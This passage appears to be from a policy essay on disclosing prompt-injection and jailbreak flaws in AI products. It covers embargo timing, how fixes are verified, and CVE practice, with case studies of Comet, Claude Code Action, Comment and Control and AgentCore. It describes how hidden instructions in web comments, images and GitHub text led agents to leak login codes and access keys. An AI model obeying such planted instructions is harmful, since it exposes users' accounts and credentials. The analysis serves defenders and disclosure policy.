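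Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes attacks on language models as a kind of malware with seven stages, from initial access to the attacker's final goal. This comparison can help vendors decide where to stop an attack. A vendor that can't prevent the injection, which is the first stage, may still be able to stop the attacker from planting a lasting memory or reaching another system. Private reports about those later stages can lead to repairs.

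### The case for restraint

Disesdi Susanna Cox, a security writer, agrees with Bargury that nobody can patch these attacks, but she concludes that publishing successful prompts makes everyone less safe. *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC* (Miessler, 2025) quotes her November 2025 essay at length. Cox argues that because the possible rewordings are endless, an attacker needs only one published prompt to start from and can vary it until something works.

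David C's advice on monitoring supports her argument. He expects attackers to need several attempts to refine an injection, and recommends watching for failed actions as an early sign of an attack. An attacker who starts with a working example may not produce those failures.

Miessler disagrees. He writes that defenders need to see how attacks work, that a defence which stops 50% to 90% of them is still valuable, and that capable attackers can already generate their own. He compares published prompts to Metasploit, a public toolkit of ready-made attacks, which drew the same objection. Testers he knows share only the technique, not the prompts that worked against their clients.

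Attackers' use of other published tools gives Cox some support. IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* reports that government-backed hackers took up Mimikatz, a widely used attack tool, almost immediately after its release. Miessler cites an analysis that favoured publication, but his own AI system produced it and he calls its results mixed. Google's findings are better evidence for Miessler, since they suggest few people were copying advanced injections onto the web by early 2026.

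Miessler's point about partial defences also supports waiting. If a vendor can halve an attack's success rate, users are better off if it does so before the details come out. OpenAI made such a change to Atlas in December 2025, after its automated attacker found a new class of injections. It trained a more resistant model and gave it to every Atlas user. Users had fewer options because they couldn't retrain the model or add a safeguard to OpenAI's servers. They could stay logged out of their accounts, give the agent narrower tasks and check its requests for confirmation.

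*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to weigh these claims. It was written before prompt injection had a name, and it covers AI research that people might misuse, such as programs that generate fake news. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether attackers can apply it. They also ask whether defenders have an effective solution and how easily it can spread.

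Miessler is probably right that the best attackers gain little from publication. It most helps those in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Ready-made code widens that zone to include people with very little skill, and a working injection or jailbreak may do the same.

Shevlane and Dafoe think publishing software flaws often favours defenders because patches are quick to make, complete and easy to distribute. They contrast this with a flaw in master-key locks. In 2003 a researcher published a method for deriving a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Prompt injection resembles the lock flaw because the surest remedy is to take powers away from the agent. But changing a hosted service is much easier than replacing locks all over the world, so a partial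 remedy can at least spread quickly.

### When delay is worth having

If publication adds A attacks a day and the warning helps people avoid P attacks a day, the net daily harm of publication is A − P. If that number is positive and never changes, another day of secrecy helps as much on day 90 as on day 1, so the researcher should never publish. If it is negative from the start, every day of waiting does harm. A delay with an end date makes sense only if protection improves enough during the delay to move A − P from above zero to below it.

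In a hypothetical case, publication would cause ten more attacks a day and prevent four, so waiting is right. On day 20 the vendor closes the main route to harm, and publication would now cause one more attack a day and prevent three. If the researcher still waits until day 90, users suffer a net 140 more attacks over those 70 days than if the researcher had published on day 20. If the vendor changes nothing, publishing on day 90 is no better than publishing on day 1.

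Publishing can also become the better choice when attackers find the flaw themselves, because keeping it secret then offers little protection. Project Zero's seven-day rule covers that case, but a researcher can't plan an embargo around such a discovery. A vendor that asks for time should be able to name the change it plans, such as a retrained model, a blocked route or a warning to deployers. The researcher may still have to set a publication date before knowing whether the vendor will make the change, because the date can be what makes the vendor act, as with ordinary bugs.

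### A coding agent and a weapons jailbreak

A prompt injection might, for example, make a coding agent send a developer's access keys to a stranger. The vendor can stop the agent from contacting unknown addresses, and developers can keep valuable keys off the machine where it runs. It is worth briefly delaying publication so the vendor can release that update. The researcher can then publish how the keys got out, even though the agent will still follow hidden instructions, because developers can use the details to guard against other routes.

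If the vendor isn't preparing an update, the precautions developers can take themselves may be enough to justify publishing immediately, at least without the attack text. The ordinary bug that Cursor left open for more than six months shows how a delay can achieve nothing. According to Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?*, Cursor responded publicly only after Mindgard published. Cursor then described security as a responsibility it shared with users, who until then had not known there was anything for them to do.

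Publishing a jailbreak that yields instructions for a weapon, like the one reported to xAI, would protect almost no one, because third parties can't act on the warning. It could do a lot of harm, although someone who obtains the instructions still needs materials and skill to use them. Delay is worthwhile while the vendor trains the model to refuse or adds a filter. But close variants may still work afterwards, and publication would offer no more protection than before. Publishing the text may therefore never do more good than harm.

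If a vendor doesn't respond, the researcher has no reason to expect an improvement, but the text of the jailbreak is just as dangerous. The researcher can publish only the fact that the jailbreak exists, as happened in the xAI case. This gives attackers little and lets customers and governments put pressure on the vendor. Even a cooperative vendor can't repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

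Some researchers argue that it is too late for restraint. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) says that jailbreaks and models without safeguards are already plentiful, and urges researchers to expose these flaws before models can help with extreme harm. The supply of existing jailbreaks lowers A for a new one that is no stronger. But Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that one more paper adds little to existing work, because every researcher could make the same excuse. They want each researcher to ask what the whole field should do. The argument for exposing flaws early applies only until models can help with extreme harm, after which the same reasoning favours caution.

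### How much to publish

A researcher can publish different parts of a finding on different dates. The condition for useful delay gives a separate answer for each part:

| What the researcher publishes | Injection in a coding agent | Jailbreak for weapons information |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: the product and the harm | At once, if users can take precautions | At once, with no hint of the method |
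| Architecture: which part of the product failed | After the vendor closes the route, or once it is clear that it won't | After the vendor blocks the whole method, if at all |
| Redacted example: the attack with its key wording removed | With the architecture | Only if readers can't rebuild the attack |
| Full example: text that others can copy | After it stops working, if defenders need it | Not while it or close variants work |

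A researcher publishing an injection attack can describe the route and redact the wording. In a jailbreak, the attacker supplies the forbidden question, so the wording around it is the valuable part. Removing harmful questions from a jailbreak template therefore protects little if the template still works with new ones. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) came with a library of attack templates from which its authors had removed harmful content. They had reported their findings to OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic in January 2026, and the vendors were still working on the reports when the researchers submitted the paper.

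*ADVERSA* (2026) was more cautious. It named the general approaches that worked, such as claiming an academic purpose, but withheld the exact prompts and offered the full material to researchers on request. Its author did not notify vendors, because these approaches were already well known. That is a reasonable ground for publishing the approaches without an embargo, but vendors could still have used the exact prompts to test their models.

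The usual argument for publishing full examples is that defenders have less time than attackers. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) recommends notifying vendors 60 to 90 days ahead and then releasing attack code where appropriate, since attackers will always find time to rebuild it and defenders may not. Nasr and colleagues published their methods and some successful attacks because, without strong public tests, companies would trust defences that only appear to work. *Blind Compliance* (2026) printed a jailbreak that was already circulating freely, because analysing its language required the text.

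Leaving out code may not delay attackers for long either. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes a system that turns published descriptions of jailbreaks into working programs. The paper acknowledges that this may make misuse easier. A detailed account of a method can therefore be almost as useful to an attacker as the code, so a researcher who wants to withhold the attack may also have to withhold part of the explanation.

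Withholding material also does not help defenders by itself. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Half released their code or prompts. In each half, only 4 of 27 papers reported a flaw to those responsible, controlled access to the material or gave defenders specific advice about language models.

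## When a flaw in a hosted AI product counts as fixed, 2025 to 2026

A researcher who delays publishing an attack until it stops working needs a way to tell when that happens. Outsiders can't download and test a new version of a hosted service, and the vendor can change its servers without announcing it. If the attack fails, engineers may have fixed the flaw, or they may only be testing a filter on some accounts.

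It is also hard to confirm a fix because a model can answer the same input differently each time, so an attack that fails once may work on the next try. Vendors also replace their models often, and a new model may be vulnerable to an attack that the old one was trained to resist. New apps can reintroduce a flaw too. OpenAI added a check on image addresses to ChatGPT's website in 2023, then released desktop apps without it in 2024.

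### Three meanings of "fixed"

A vendor that says it has fixed a prompt injection or a jailbreak may be making any of three claims:

- **It has blocked this input.** The text in the researcher's report no longer works. A filter that recognises the text is enough, and a rewording may get past it.
- **It has removed this route.** The product can no longer cause the harm in the way the researcher showed, whatever the attacker writes. An assistant that can't load outside images can't leak data through them.
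- **This class of attack now succeeds at a measured rate.** The vendor has run many attacks of the same kind and counted the successes, for example 1 in 100.

A removed route is usually the easiest of these claims to verify, because ordinary code behaves the same way every time. A measured rate takes far more work to check, but it is the only useful claim when the harm lies in what the model says or decides. Vendors and researchers can also mean different things by "fixed" without noticing, which may have happened with Perplexity's Comet browser.

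### Brave's reports on Comet

Comet has an AI assistant that can open web pages and act in the user's accounts. Brave, which makes a competing browser and was building a similar assistant, examined it in July 2025. Chaikin and Sahib explain in *Agentic Browser Security* that when a user asked for a summary of a page, Comet gave the page's text to its model without separating it from the user's request. A stranger could therefore hide instructions for the assistant in a comment on a public forum. In Brave's demonstration, the user asked only for a summary, but the assistant also handed over a login code from the user's e-mail, which let the attacker take over the user's Perplexity account.

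Brave gives these dates:

- **25 July 2025:** Brave finds the flaw and reports it to Perplexity.
- **27 July:** Perplexity acknowledges the report and makes a first fix.
- **28 July:** Brave retests, finds the fix incomplete and sends more details.
- **11 August:** Brave gives Perplexity a week's notice of publication.
- **13 August:** Brave tests again and concludes that the flaw "appears to be patched".
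- **20 August:** Brave publishes, 26 days after its report.
- **After publication:** Brave tests further and finds that Perplexity still hasn't fully mitigated this kind of attack. It reports the problem again and adds a correction to its post, without a date.

Chaikin and Sahib do not say how many times they tried the attack on 13 August or whether they varied it. Perplexity may have blocked the text they sent while a different wording still worked. Alternatively, the attack may have worked only occasionally, or Perplexity may have changed something after the test. The correction slightly favours the first explanation, because it refers to "the kind of attack described here", while the August test concerned the reported vulnerability. Brave could not look at the code to find out which explanation was right.

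The mistaken result mattered because the post described the attack in detail and told readers that the danger was apparently over. A 90-day deadline would have given Perplexity until 23 October. However, two days before its last test, Brave had already announced that it would publish, so it might have done so on 20 August even if the test had shown that the attack still worked.

Chaikin and Sahib also recommended changes that would have been easier to test. They wanted the browser to ask the user before any sensitive action, such as sending an e-mail, and to make the assistant's powers unavailable during ordinary browsing. If Perplexity had made Comet ask for approval before opening the user's e-mail, Brave could have checked in a few minutes whether the approval box appeared, and the result would not have depended on how the attacker worded the instructions.

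On 1 October Brave reported another prompt injection flaw in Comet. When a user asked the assistant about a screenshot, it would follow instructions in the image that were too faint for a person to notice. A filter that cleans a page's text would miss them. Brave published the flaw on 21 October, and its timeline lists no fix. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib suspect that Comet used text recognition on the image, but could not be sure because Comet's code is not public.

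The same post describes Fellou, another AI browser, which showed some resistance to hidden instructions but obeyed visible ones. A vendor could truthfully report a low success rate for attacks in hidden text while attacks in visible text still worked, so a measured rate means little unless the vendor says which attacks it counted. Sahib argues in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that these later findings showed the Comet flaw was not an isolated case of bad practice.

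### How many failed attacks are enough

If the Comet attack had still worked 2% of the time on 13 August, even a careful tester who ran it 50 times would have had about a 36% chance of seeing no success (0.98^50, assuming independent tries).

A tester can rule out a success rate of p or higher with 95% confidence if n tries all fail and (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability of that happening at a success rate of p, is at most 0.05. Ruling out a rate of 1% or higher takes 299 tries. Dividing 3 by the rate gives the approximate number needed.

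| Straight failures | Success rate the tester can rule out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% or higher |
| 50 | 5.8% or higher |
| 299 | 1% or higher |
| 2,995 | 0.1% or higher |

If one of the tries succeeds, the tester needs 473 tries in total instead of 299 to reach the same conclusion about a 1% rate.

A short retest can still give good evidence that the vendor changed something. If an attack used to work half the time, it would fail five times in a row by chance only about 3% of the time. But five failures are very weak evidence that the attack no longer works. Even a 1% success rate can do a lot of damage, because one hidden comment can reach many readers with no extra work by the attacker. If 10,000 people asked their browsers to summarise a page with the comment, about 100 of them would be victims.

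The arithmetic assumes that every try has the same chance of success and that one result doesn't affect the next. Both assumptions may be wrong if the vendor changes the model halfway through the test. The vendor might also notice 300 similar attacks from one account and block it, so the later failures wouldn't be evidence of how well other users are protected.

The result is even more misleading if the attacker adapts. An attack might have 100 possible wordings, of which 99 never work and one works half the time. A tester who picks a wording at random for each try would succeed 0.5% of the time, so a claim that the rate is below 1% would be true. But an attacker could try each wording five times on their own account, which would take at most 500 tries and have a 97% chance of finding the one that works. They could then use it on other people with a 50% success rate.

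*The Attacker Moves Second* found gaps at least as large in real defences. A vendor that reports a rate should therefore report how many tries the attacker had and whether the attacker could learn from failures. Without those details, a researcher can't tell whether a better rate comes from a stronger defence or a weaker test.

### Novee's reports on Claude Code Action

Removing an attack route avoids most of this arithmetic, but an attacker may find another. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, lets projects run jobs automatically when someone proposes a change or files a bug report. Anthropic's Claude Code Action runs its coding agent, Claude Code, in those jobs. Microsoft (2026) pointed out that the agent reads text from strangers on a machine that may also hold cloud credentials, keys to outside services and tokens for publishing software.

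Elad Meged, a founding engineer at the security company Novee, tested the agent in Anthropic's own project with its default settings. According to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*, an injection in a bug report let an attacker run programs on the machine and steal credentials for GitHub and for Anthropic's API. Several times, Anthropic patched what Novee had reported and Novee then found another way to get secrets out.

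SC Media describes a later finding in which Claude Code leaked data through its requests to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, the agent could visit any page on the site without asking, including pages an attacker could create. Wiz reports that Anthropic ended this access in version 2.1.163 and published an advisory on 13 June 2026. The flaw appears to be the last of Novee's findings, since Meged says the final one needed no connection to an attacker's server and no earlier fix had stopped it.

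In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Meged says each patch showed Novee which behaviour Anthropic now counted as safe, and so where to look next. Anthropic paid a bounty in every round, but Meged thinks paying for each bypass separately gives a "perverse signal" that the matter is closed when the underlying exposure remains.

He also says that Anthropic's fixes "weren't inadequate or lazy", that the company ran dozens of checks, and that each patch closed the hole he had reported. The attacks became harder to detect with every round. He thinks Anthropic was right to pay, says it treated Novee well, and sees no bad faith.

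Both judgements can be correct, because Anthropic could truthfully say each time that it had removed a route while the design that kept producing routes remained. Meged blames the harness, the ordinary software around the model that approves its actions and carries them out. The harness approved an action as safe early on, and later parts of the system relied on that approval without checking again. For example, reading a file may be harmless until another part of the system posts the contents in public. A structural fix would check again at that point. Meged found similar weaknesses in coding agents from Google and OpenAI, which supports his diagnosis. However, he builds automated security tests for a living, and the interview gives neither the number of rounds nor their dates.

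Researchers could inspect Anthropic's patches to Claude Code because customers install it and each release has a version number. Being able to inspect them helped Novee find the next vulnerability. Brave, by contrast, could only guess what Perplexity had changed in Comet.

Other researchers had similar experiences with Anthropic's coding tools. Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* describes a flaw in Claude Code Desktop that could send a developer's private files to an attacker. Anthropic first blocked the direct way of reading the files. Noma Labs got around that patch, and Anthropic then released a broader fix.

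In January 2026, GMO Flatt Security researcher RyotaK reported a flaw in Claude Code Action that could have let an attacker tamper with the tool itself and so reach the projects that use it. Anthropic fixed the main bypass within four days and added further protections through the spring, according to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*. Either the first patch or the last added protection could count as the fix. Under Project Zero's 90+30 rule, a patch on day 4 would lead to publication on day 34, while Anthropic was still strengthening the product. Waiting for the last protection would have kept users uninformed for months after the main bypass was fixed.

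Fixing one part of a defence can also make the rest look sounder than it is. Claude Code has a sandbox that limits which sites the agent can contact. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic fixed one way around it on 26 November 2025, but that a researcher named Guan found another, which worked from the sandbox's general release on 20 October 2025 until version 2.1.90 in April 2026. Customers who installed the November update therefore remained exposed for at least four more months. Anthropic closed Guan's report as a duplicate. Cybernews reports that a researcher accused the company of fixing both flaws without properly informing users.

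### Which repair should stop the clock

Blocking the reported text is a sensible emergency measure, but it should not stop a disclosure clock for either prompt injection or a jailbreak.

For a prompt injection that steals data or makes an agent act, the disclosure clock should stop when the vendor removes the route that lets the injection do so. A vendor can make that change within 90 days, and it should still work after a change of model because it doesn't depend on how the model responds. Requiring a low success rate for all injections would be too strict, since no vendor knows how to guarantee one.

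Novee's experience is the main difficulty with this rule, because a vendor could meet one deadline after another without ever changing the design. If the researcher gets around the patch and reaches the same files by nearly the same path, as Noma Labs did, the repair has failed and the original deadline should still apply. A different route is a new finding and should get its own report and its own 90 days. Once several routes result from the same design decision, the researcher can report that decision as a flaw and set a deadline for changing it.

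When an injection distorts the model's judgement, as in Thacker's security-log example, the vendor can only report how often the attack succeeds. The researcher and vendor should agree on a target rate and a test when the report is filed, or the vendor could later call any improvement a fix. If they can't agree, the deadline should still run, and once it passes the researcher can warn users without publishing the attack text.

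Before a jailbreak counts as fixed, its success rate also needs to be measured against an attacker who can adapt. If the rate meets the target and variants of the jailbreak fail too, the researcher should be allowed to publish roughly how it worked, but not its text.

| Flaw | What should stop the clock | What the vendor should reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug on the vendor's servers | A correction to the faulty code | The date and the products it covers |
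| Injection that leaks data or triggers an action | Removal of the route | The new limit, where it applies and how to test it |
| Injection that distorts the model's judgement | An agreed success rate | The attacks, tries, successes and model version |
| Jailbreak | An agreed rate against an adaptive attacker | The same figures, plus the attacker's budget and knowledge of the defence |

The researcher also needs an account with the same protections as an ordinary customer's, and the vendor's permission to make several hundred attempts without being blocked. The vendor can explain the details of a repair privately during the embargo. Vendors may otherwise object that explaining it shows attackers where to look next, and Meged's account of the patches partly supports that objection. The public needs to know when the change took effect, which apps have it and what an attacker can still do, whether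 or not the repair gets a CVE identifier.

A measured rate also goes out of date. If a vendor trains one model to resist an attack and replaces it three months later, the old result may not apply to the new model. The vendor should run the same test on the new model before the switch, and reopen the report if the attack succeeds more often.

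## Advisories and CVE identifiers for hosted AI services, 2024 to 2026

A vendor that fixes a flaw in a hosted AI service still has to decide whether to tell customers about it. It can publish an advisory, assign a CVE identifier, do both, or say nothing. For years, cloud companies disclosed flaws only when customers had to act. Since 2024, Microsoft and Google Cloud have promised identifiers for their most serious cloud flaws even when customers have nothing to install. But some AI flaws that required customers to act have received no identifier.

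### Who assigns an identifier

The CVE Program is a voluntary international effort to catalogue publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. It authorises organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) to assign identifiers for their own range of products or research. Many CNAs are vendors that number the flaws in their own products. Others are researchers, coordinators and companies that run bug bounties. The CVE Program's current rules, *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect on 25 August 2026.

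A researcher must first ask the CNA whose range best fits the flaw, which is often the vendor. If the vendor refuses, the next step depends on whether the flaw is public:

- **Already public.** If the CNA refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, the Root must have another CNA assign an identifier within 72 hours of learning of the refusal.
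- **Still private.** If the CNA decides that there is no vulnerability, the researcher has to go through a dispute process, for which the rules set no comparable time limit.

A researcher may get past a vendor's refusal to assign a CVE identifier faster after publishing a flaw than during an embargo. The 2026 rules require every CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) to accept requests without imposing terms that would prevent publication of the CVE record. A CNA that accepts requests only under such terms loses its right to decide first whether to assign an identifier.

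### Why hosted services were left out, and what changed

Companies use CVE identifiers mainly to check whether they are running a vulnerable version that needs updating, but customers of a hosted service have no version to update. According to Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024), cloud companies therefore did not disclose flaws they had fixed unless customers had to act. The CVE Program's older *CVE Counting Rules* similarly required a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) to check whether customers controlled the software or whether the flaw existed only in an online service.

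The CVE Program's board approved new rules in May 2024, and they took effect that August. Microsoft announced its own change between those dates, on 27 June, and Google Cloud later made a similar commitment. The three policies now cover different flaws:

- **CVE Program.** A CNA should disclose a flaw and assign an identifier if the flaw could cause significant harm, or if it "requires action or risk assessment" by anyone other than the CNA or the vendor. Either condition is enough. A CNA must not decide solely on the type of technology, and the rules give cloud services and artificial intelligence as examples.
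- **Microsoft.** It issues identifiers for critical cloud flaws "regardless of whether customers need to install a patch" or do anything else to protect themselves.
- **Google Cloud.** It assigns identifiers to critical flaws in its products even if users don't have to act, and publishes advisories for them on its bulletins page, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*.

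The CVE rules use "should" for recommendations, so a vendor can decline to assign an identifier to a serious flaw without breaking a mandatory rule. The two companies' promises are narrower than the recommendation, because they apply only to flaws the company itself rates as critical.

Suppose a hosted assistant opened some files without recording them in a customer's audit log, and the vendor rated the flaw below critical. The vendor could fix it without the customer installing anything, but a customer that had relied on the log to investigate a leak would need to review that investigation. The CVE Program's wording would favour assigning an identifier because customers have a risk to assess, but the promises about critical flaws would not cover this one.

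Google Cloud's bulletins seem to follow this division. Its *Security bulletins* describe a flaw in BigQuery, Dataform and Colab Enterprise that could let an attacker take over another customer's code repositories. Google rated the flaw critical and assigned it CVE-2026-14934, although customers did not need to take any action. In September 2025, Google Cloud's *Security Bulletins* described flaws in Looker Studio, a reporting tool, that gave unauthorised access to data through several features, including Conversational Analytics. Google rated these high, one level below critical, and listed no CVE identifier. It still told customers what had happened and that it had found no evidence of attacks.

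Microsoft's notices can be very brief. For several cloud flaws in May 2025, including one in Power Apps that could disclose information, Microsoft used the same two sentences to tell users that it had already fully mitigated the flaw and that they did not need to do anything. TechBriefly's *Microsoft confirms critical cloud vulnerabilities no action needed* (2025) quotes both sentences.

### Which AI flaws qualify

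The CVE Program defines a vulnerability by its effect on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a product, or by whether it allows someone to violate a security policy. A prompt injection that makes an assistant send private files to a stranger fits this definition. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists. If a fix is only partial, the CNA may treat the remaining flaw as a new vulnerability.

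Jailbreaks fit the rules less well, because getting around "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" should not normally count as a vulnerability. A vendor could describe almost any filter on a model's inputs and outputs this way. The rules make an exception for a technique that is "fundamentally ineffective", and a researcher could cite the detectors that adaptive attackers beat in 2025 as examples. But the rules don't define how ineffective a defence has to be, so the CNA has to judge. If it can't reach a clear decision after a reasonable effort, it should assign an identifier.

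### Comment and Control

In April 2026 Aonan Guan, who also found the later bypass of Claude Code's sandbox, published a prompt injection attack on three AI agents that work with code on GitHub: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped him test it on the Google and GitHub agents. *Comment And Control* (Guan, 2026) describes how a stranger could submit text to a project that made an agent reveal the project's access keys on GitHub itself.

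Projects were exposed if they ran an agent on text from strangers and gave it access to their keys. GitHub withholds keys by default from some jobs that outsiders can trigger, but some projects override that setting. In the Copilot attack, a maintainer also had to assign the agent a stranger's request without seeing the instructions hidden in it.

Guan reported the flaw to Anthropic in October 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. Anthropic rated its severity 9.4 out of 10 and paid him $100 in November. It told him that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", blocked one command that the attack had used, and added security advice to its documentation. Anthropic's terms on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, offer a discretionary $100 for reports that lead it to document a security risk. That could explain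 the small payment for a critical flaw, though Anthropic changed the tool as well as the documentation.

Google paid $1,337, a figure Guan gives in his own post, although The Next Web called the sum undisclosed. He later told SecurityWeek, for *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, that Google had added warnings to the agent's standing instructions but had not removed any of its tools.

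GitHub, which Microsoft owns, first closed the report, calling the behaviour a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan replied with evidence from the product's code that GitHub had built protections against this kind of theft. GitHub reopened the report and paid him $500 in March 2026. It still described the cause as a "previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was looking for ways to restrict it further.

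None of the three vendors assigned a CVE identifier or published an advisory (Lyons, 2026, *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*). The usual reason for leaving out hosted services doesn't apply here, because projects choose which version of a tool to run, which keys to give it and what it may do with them. A project that had pinned an older version, which stops GitHub from updating it automatically, would not receive Anthropic's change until a maintainer selected a newer one.

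A critical severity rating is hard to reconcile with a decision that there was nothing to announce. Anthropic could argue that the tool was working as intended because it never promised resistance to prompt injection. The current CVE rules let a CNA exclude a default setting if its risks are consistently documented and widely known. But Anthropic expanded its documentation after Guan's report, too late to warn people who had already set up the tool.

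An identifier would not have required the vendors to claim a complete fix. Guan thinks the attack would still work on Anthropic's tool with different text, though he did not attempt a full bypass after the change. The vendors could have used a public notice to warn maintainers that the danger remained and tell them to remove tools and keys that the agent didn't need.

### Amazon's AgentCore and Strands

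Amazon Web Services (AWS) did issue a CVE identifier for a flaw in an AI service that it could fix alone. The flaw was in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a managed service on which companies run AI agents. Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, co-founders of the company Stealth, found that a logged-in user could make an agent run one of its tools without the model calling it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that AWS assigned the flaw CVE-2026-18830 and fixed it for all customers by 31 July 2026, with no action needed on their part.

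The fix did not cover Strands, the open-source software that the researchers say AgentCore is built on. Developers install Strands in their own applications, so AWS cannot protect them by changing its servers. In April someone had proposed removing a shortcut that could run a tool without involving the model, but the project closed the proposal in June without adopting it. The shortcut was still in the code on 5 August.

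Ingber and Ivgi say AWS told them this behaviour was the customer's responsibility. AWS published a documentation page that warns developers not to let outsiders shape an agent's message history, because whoever writes the last message may be able to choose which tool runs. AWS did not issue a separate identifier or a list of affected versions for Strands.

AWS has a reasonable argument for treating the two products differently. An application built on Strands is exposed only if its developer lets untrusted people supply or alter those messages. Under the CVE rules, if developers can use a product's feature safely, each application that uses it unsafely should get its own identifier. By that reasoning, the flaw is in the applications, not in Strands.

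However, the CVE rules also advise CNAs not to assign identifiers to flaws in products that were never publicly available. A company that built an agent for its own staff would therefore probably never see an identifier for a flaw in it, and its developers would have to find the documentation page themselves. Developers who might need to change their code got no alert that a vulnerability scanner could pick up, although AWS did assign an identifier to a flaw that required no action from customers.

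Google made a similar distinction between two flaws in its Agent Development Kit, which developers use to build agents. One let an attacker forge a person's approval for a sensitive action, and the other could make an agent run its tools directly. The researchers said Google assigned an identifier only to the first, because the second affected a newer feature that was off by default. This omission probably did less harm than the one for Strands, since Google fixed both flaws in the same release and anyone who updated because of the identifier also got the fix for the second flaw.

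### What customers can do after the fix

| Flaw | CVE identifier | Public notice | Work left for customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigQuery, Dataform and Colab Enterprise | CVE-2026-14934 | Security bulletin | None, according to Google |
| Looker Studio | None listed | Security bulletin | None, according to Google |
| AgentCore | CVE-2026-18830 | Security bulletin | None, according to AWS |
| Strands | None | Documentation page | Keep outsiders from shaping the message history |
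| Comment and Control | None | No advisory, though Anthropic updated its documentation | Update the tool, limit its powers, replace exposed keys |

Fixing a flaw doesn't undo earlier thefts. If an attacker copied an access key in October, a fix in November does not stop that key from working. The owner has to replace it, and will probably do so only after learning that someone might have taken it.

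Customers may also want to check their logs for signs of an attack. The vendor can search its own records, as Google did for Looker Studio, and may be the only one able to see an attack that crosses from one customer's account into another. But the customer can better judge whether a particular employee had a reason to open a file. For both searches to be useful, the customer needs to know which product was affected and when.

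Vendors of hosted services can identify affected versions by date instead of version number. vuln.today, a site that collects vulnerability records, describes a flaw in Google's Vertex AI Search for Commerce that could let an attacker read and alter another customer's data. It lists versions before 27 April 2026 as affected. A customer looking for signs of an attack can use that date as the end of the period to check, but it doesn't show when the exposure began.

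Customers also need the notice while they still have the logs. vuln.today gives 1 May 2026 as the date of the repaired version for CVE-2026-12717, a flaw in Google's BigQuery Data Transfer Service, but dates its own entry 26 August, 117 days later. A customer that first heard of the flaw from that entry and kept logs for 90 days would have had records back to 28 May only, and none from the period when it was exposed. A vendor that waits several months to publish, even for a good reason, should tell customers early enough to save their logs.

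For software that customers install, a vendor may consider the repaired code sufficient notice. When Guan complained about the later sandbox flaw in Claude Code, an Anthropic spokesperson said the repair was in a public code repository where "anyone can view" it, according to *Even Claude agrees*. Anthropic released that repair on 31 March 2026, three days before Guan reported the flaw, and Guan did not dispute the dates. But customers would have to know that a change concerned security before they looked for it, whereas attackers routinely study such changes.

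### Whether more identifiers add noise

Microsoft accepts that some customers won't want to spend time on identifiers that require no action from them. Security staff already have many reports to sort through, and they may look for an update that doesn't exist when they see a critical rating. If they see enough of these notices, they may start to ignore the ones that require action.

Better sorting partly solves the problem of notices that require no customer action. Microsoft added a column to its security guide that shows whether customers need to act, and a way for other companies' software to filter its notices. Customers who care only about updates can easily hide the rest, while those who want to review their logs can still find them. Publishing these notices is useful because customers can't search for a flaw they have never heard of.

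Microsoft and Google apply the "exclusively-hosted-service" tag to show that customers don't have to do anything. But the CVE Program's rules require CNAs to use the tag whenever every known affected product exists only as a hosted service, whether or not customers need to act. If a hosted assistant leaked its customers' access keys, the record would have to carry the tag even though every customer should replace those keys. A company that automatically hid all records with the tag would miss the warning, so vendors should mark required action separately, as Microsoft does in its own guide.

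CVE records also need to be accurate. The web company Vercel received two CVE identifiers for flaws related to those Ingber and Ivgi found at Amazon and Google. The Hacker News found that one record named the wrong package and the other gave conflicting information about which version was safe. Vercel's own advisories had the correct details, but an organisation that relied only on the CVE records could have checked the wrong software.

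The objection about noise is stronger for individual prompt injections, because a separate identifier for each rewording would make useful notices hard to find. The CVE rules avoid this by recommending separate identifiers only for flaws that vendors can fix independently. Ten wordings that leak data through the same image feature would normally share one identifier, because one repair stops them all. A second leak route that needed its own repair would get a separate identifier.

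## Flaws shared by model providers, platforms and deployers, 2025 to 2026

Several organisations usually contribute to one AI product. A company that runs a customer chatbot may rent the model from one vendor and connect it to its files with software that someone else maintains. A flaw in any of these parts can affect everyone who builds on that part. The same flaw can also appear in competing products, as when the Comment and Control attack worked against agents from three vendors. The finder has to work out who can repair what, and whether they can all keep the flaw private until the last fix is ready.

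### Who can repair what

LangFlow, an open-source framework owned by IBM, can connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting models to tools. According to OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, when a user adds a tool, LangFlow passes the user's settings to Anthropic's MCP software, which starts the program named in those settings. All of this runs on a server that belongs to a separate party, the deployer.

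| Party | What it can repair | What it has to leave to others |
|---|---|---|
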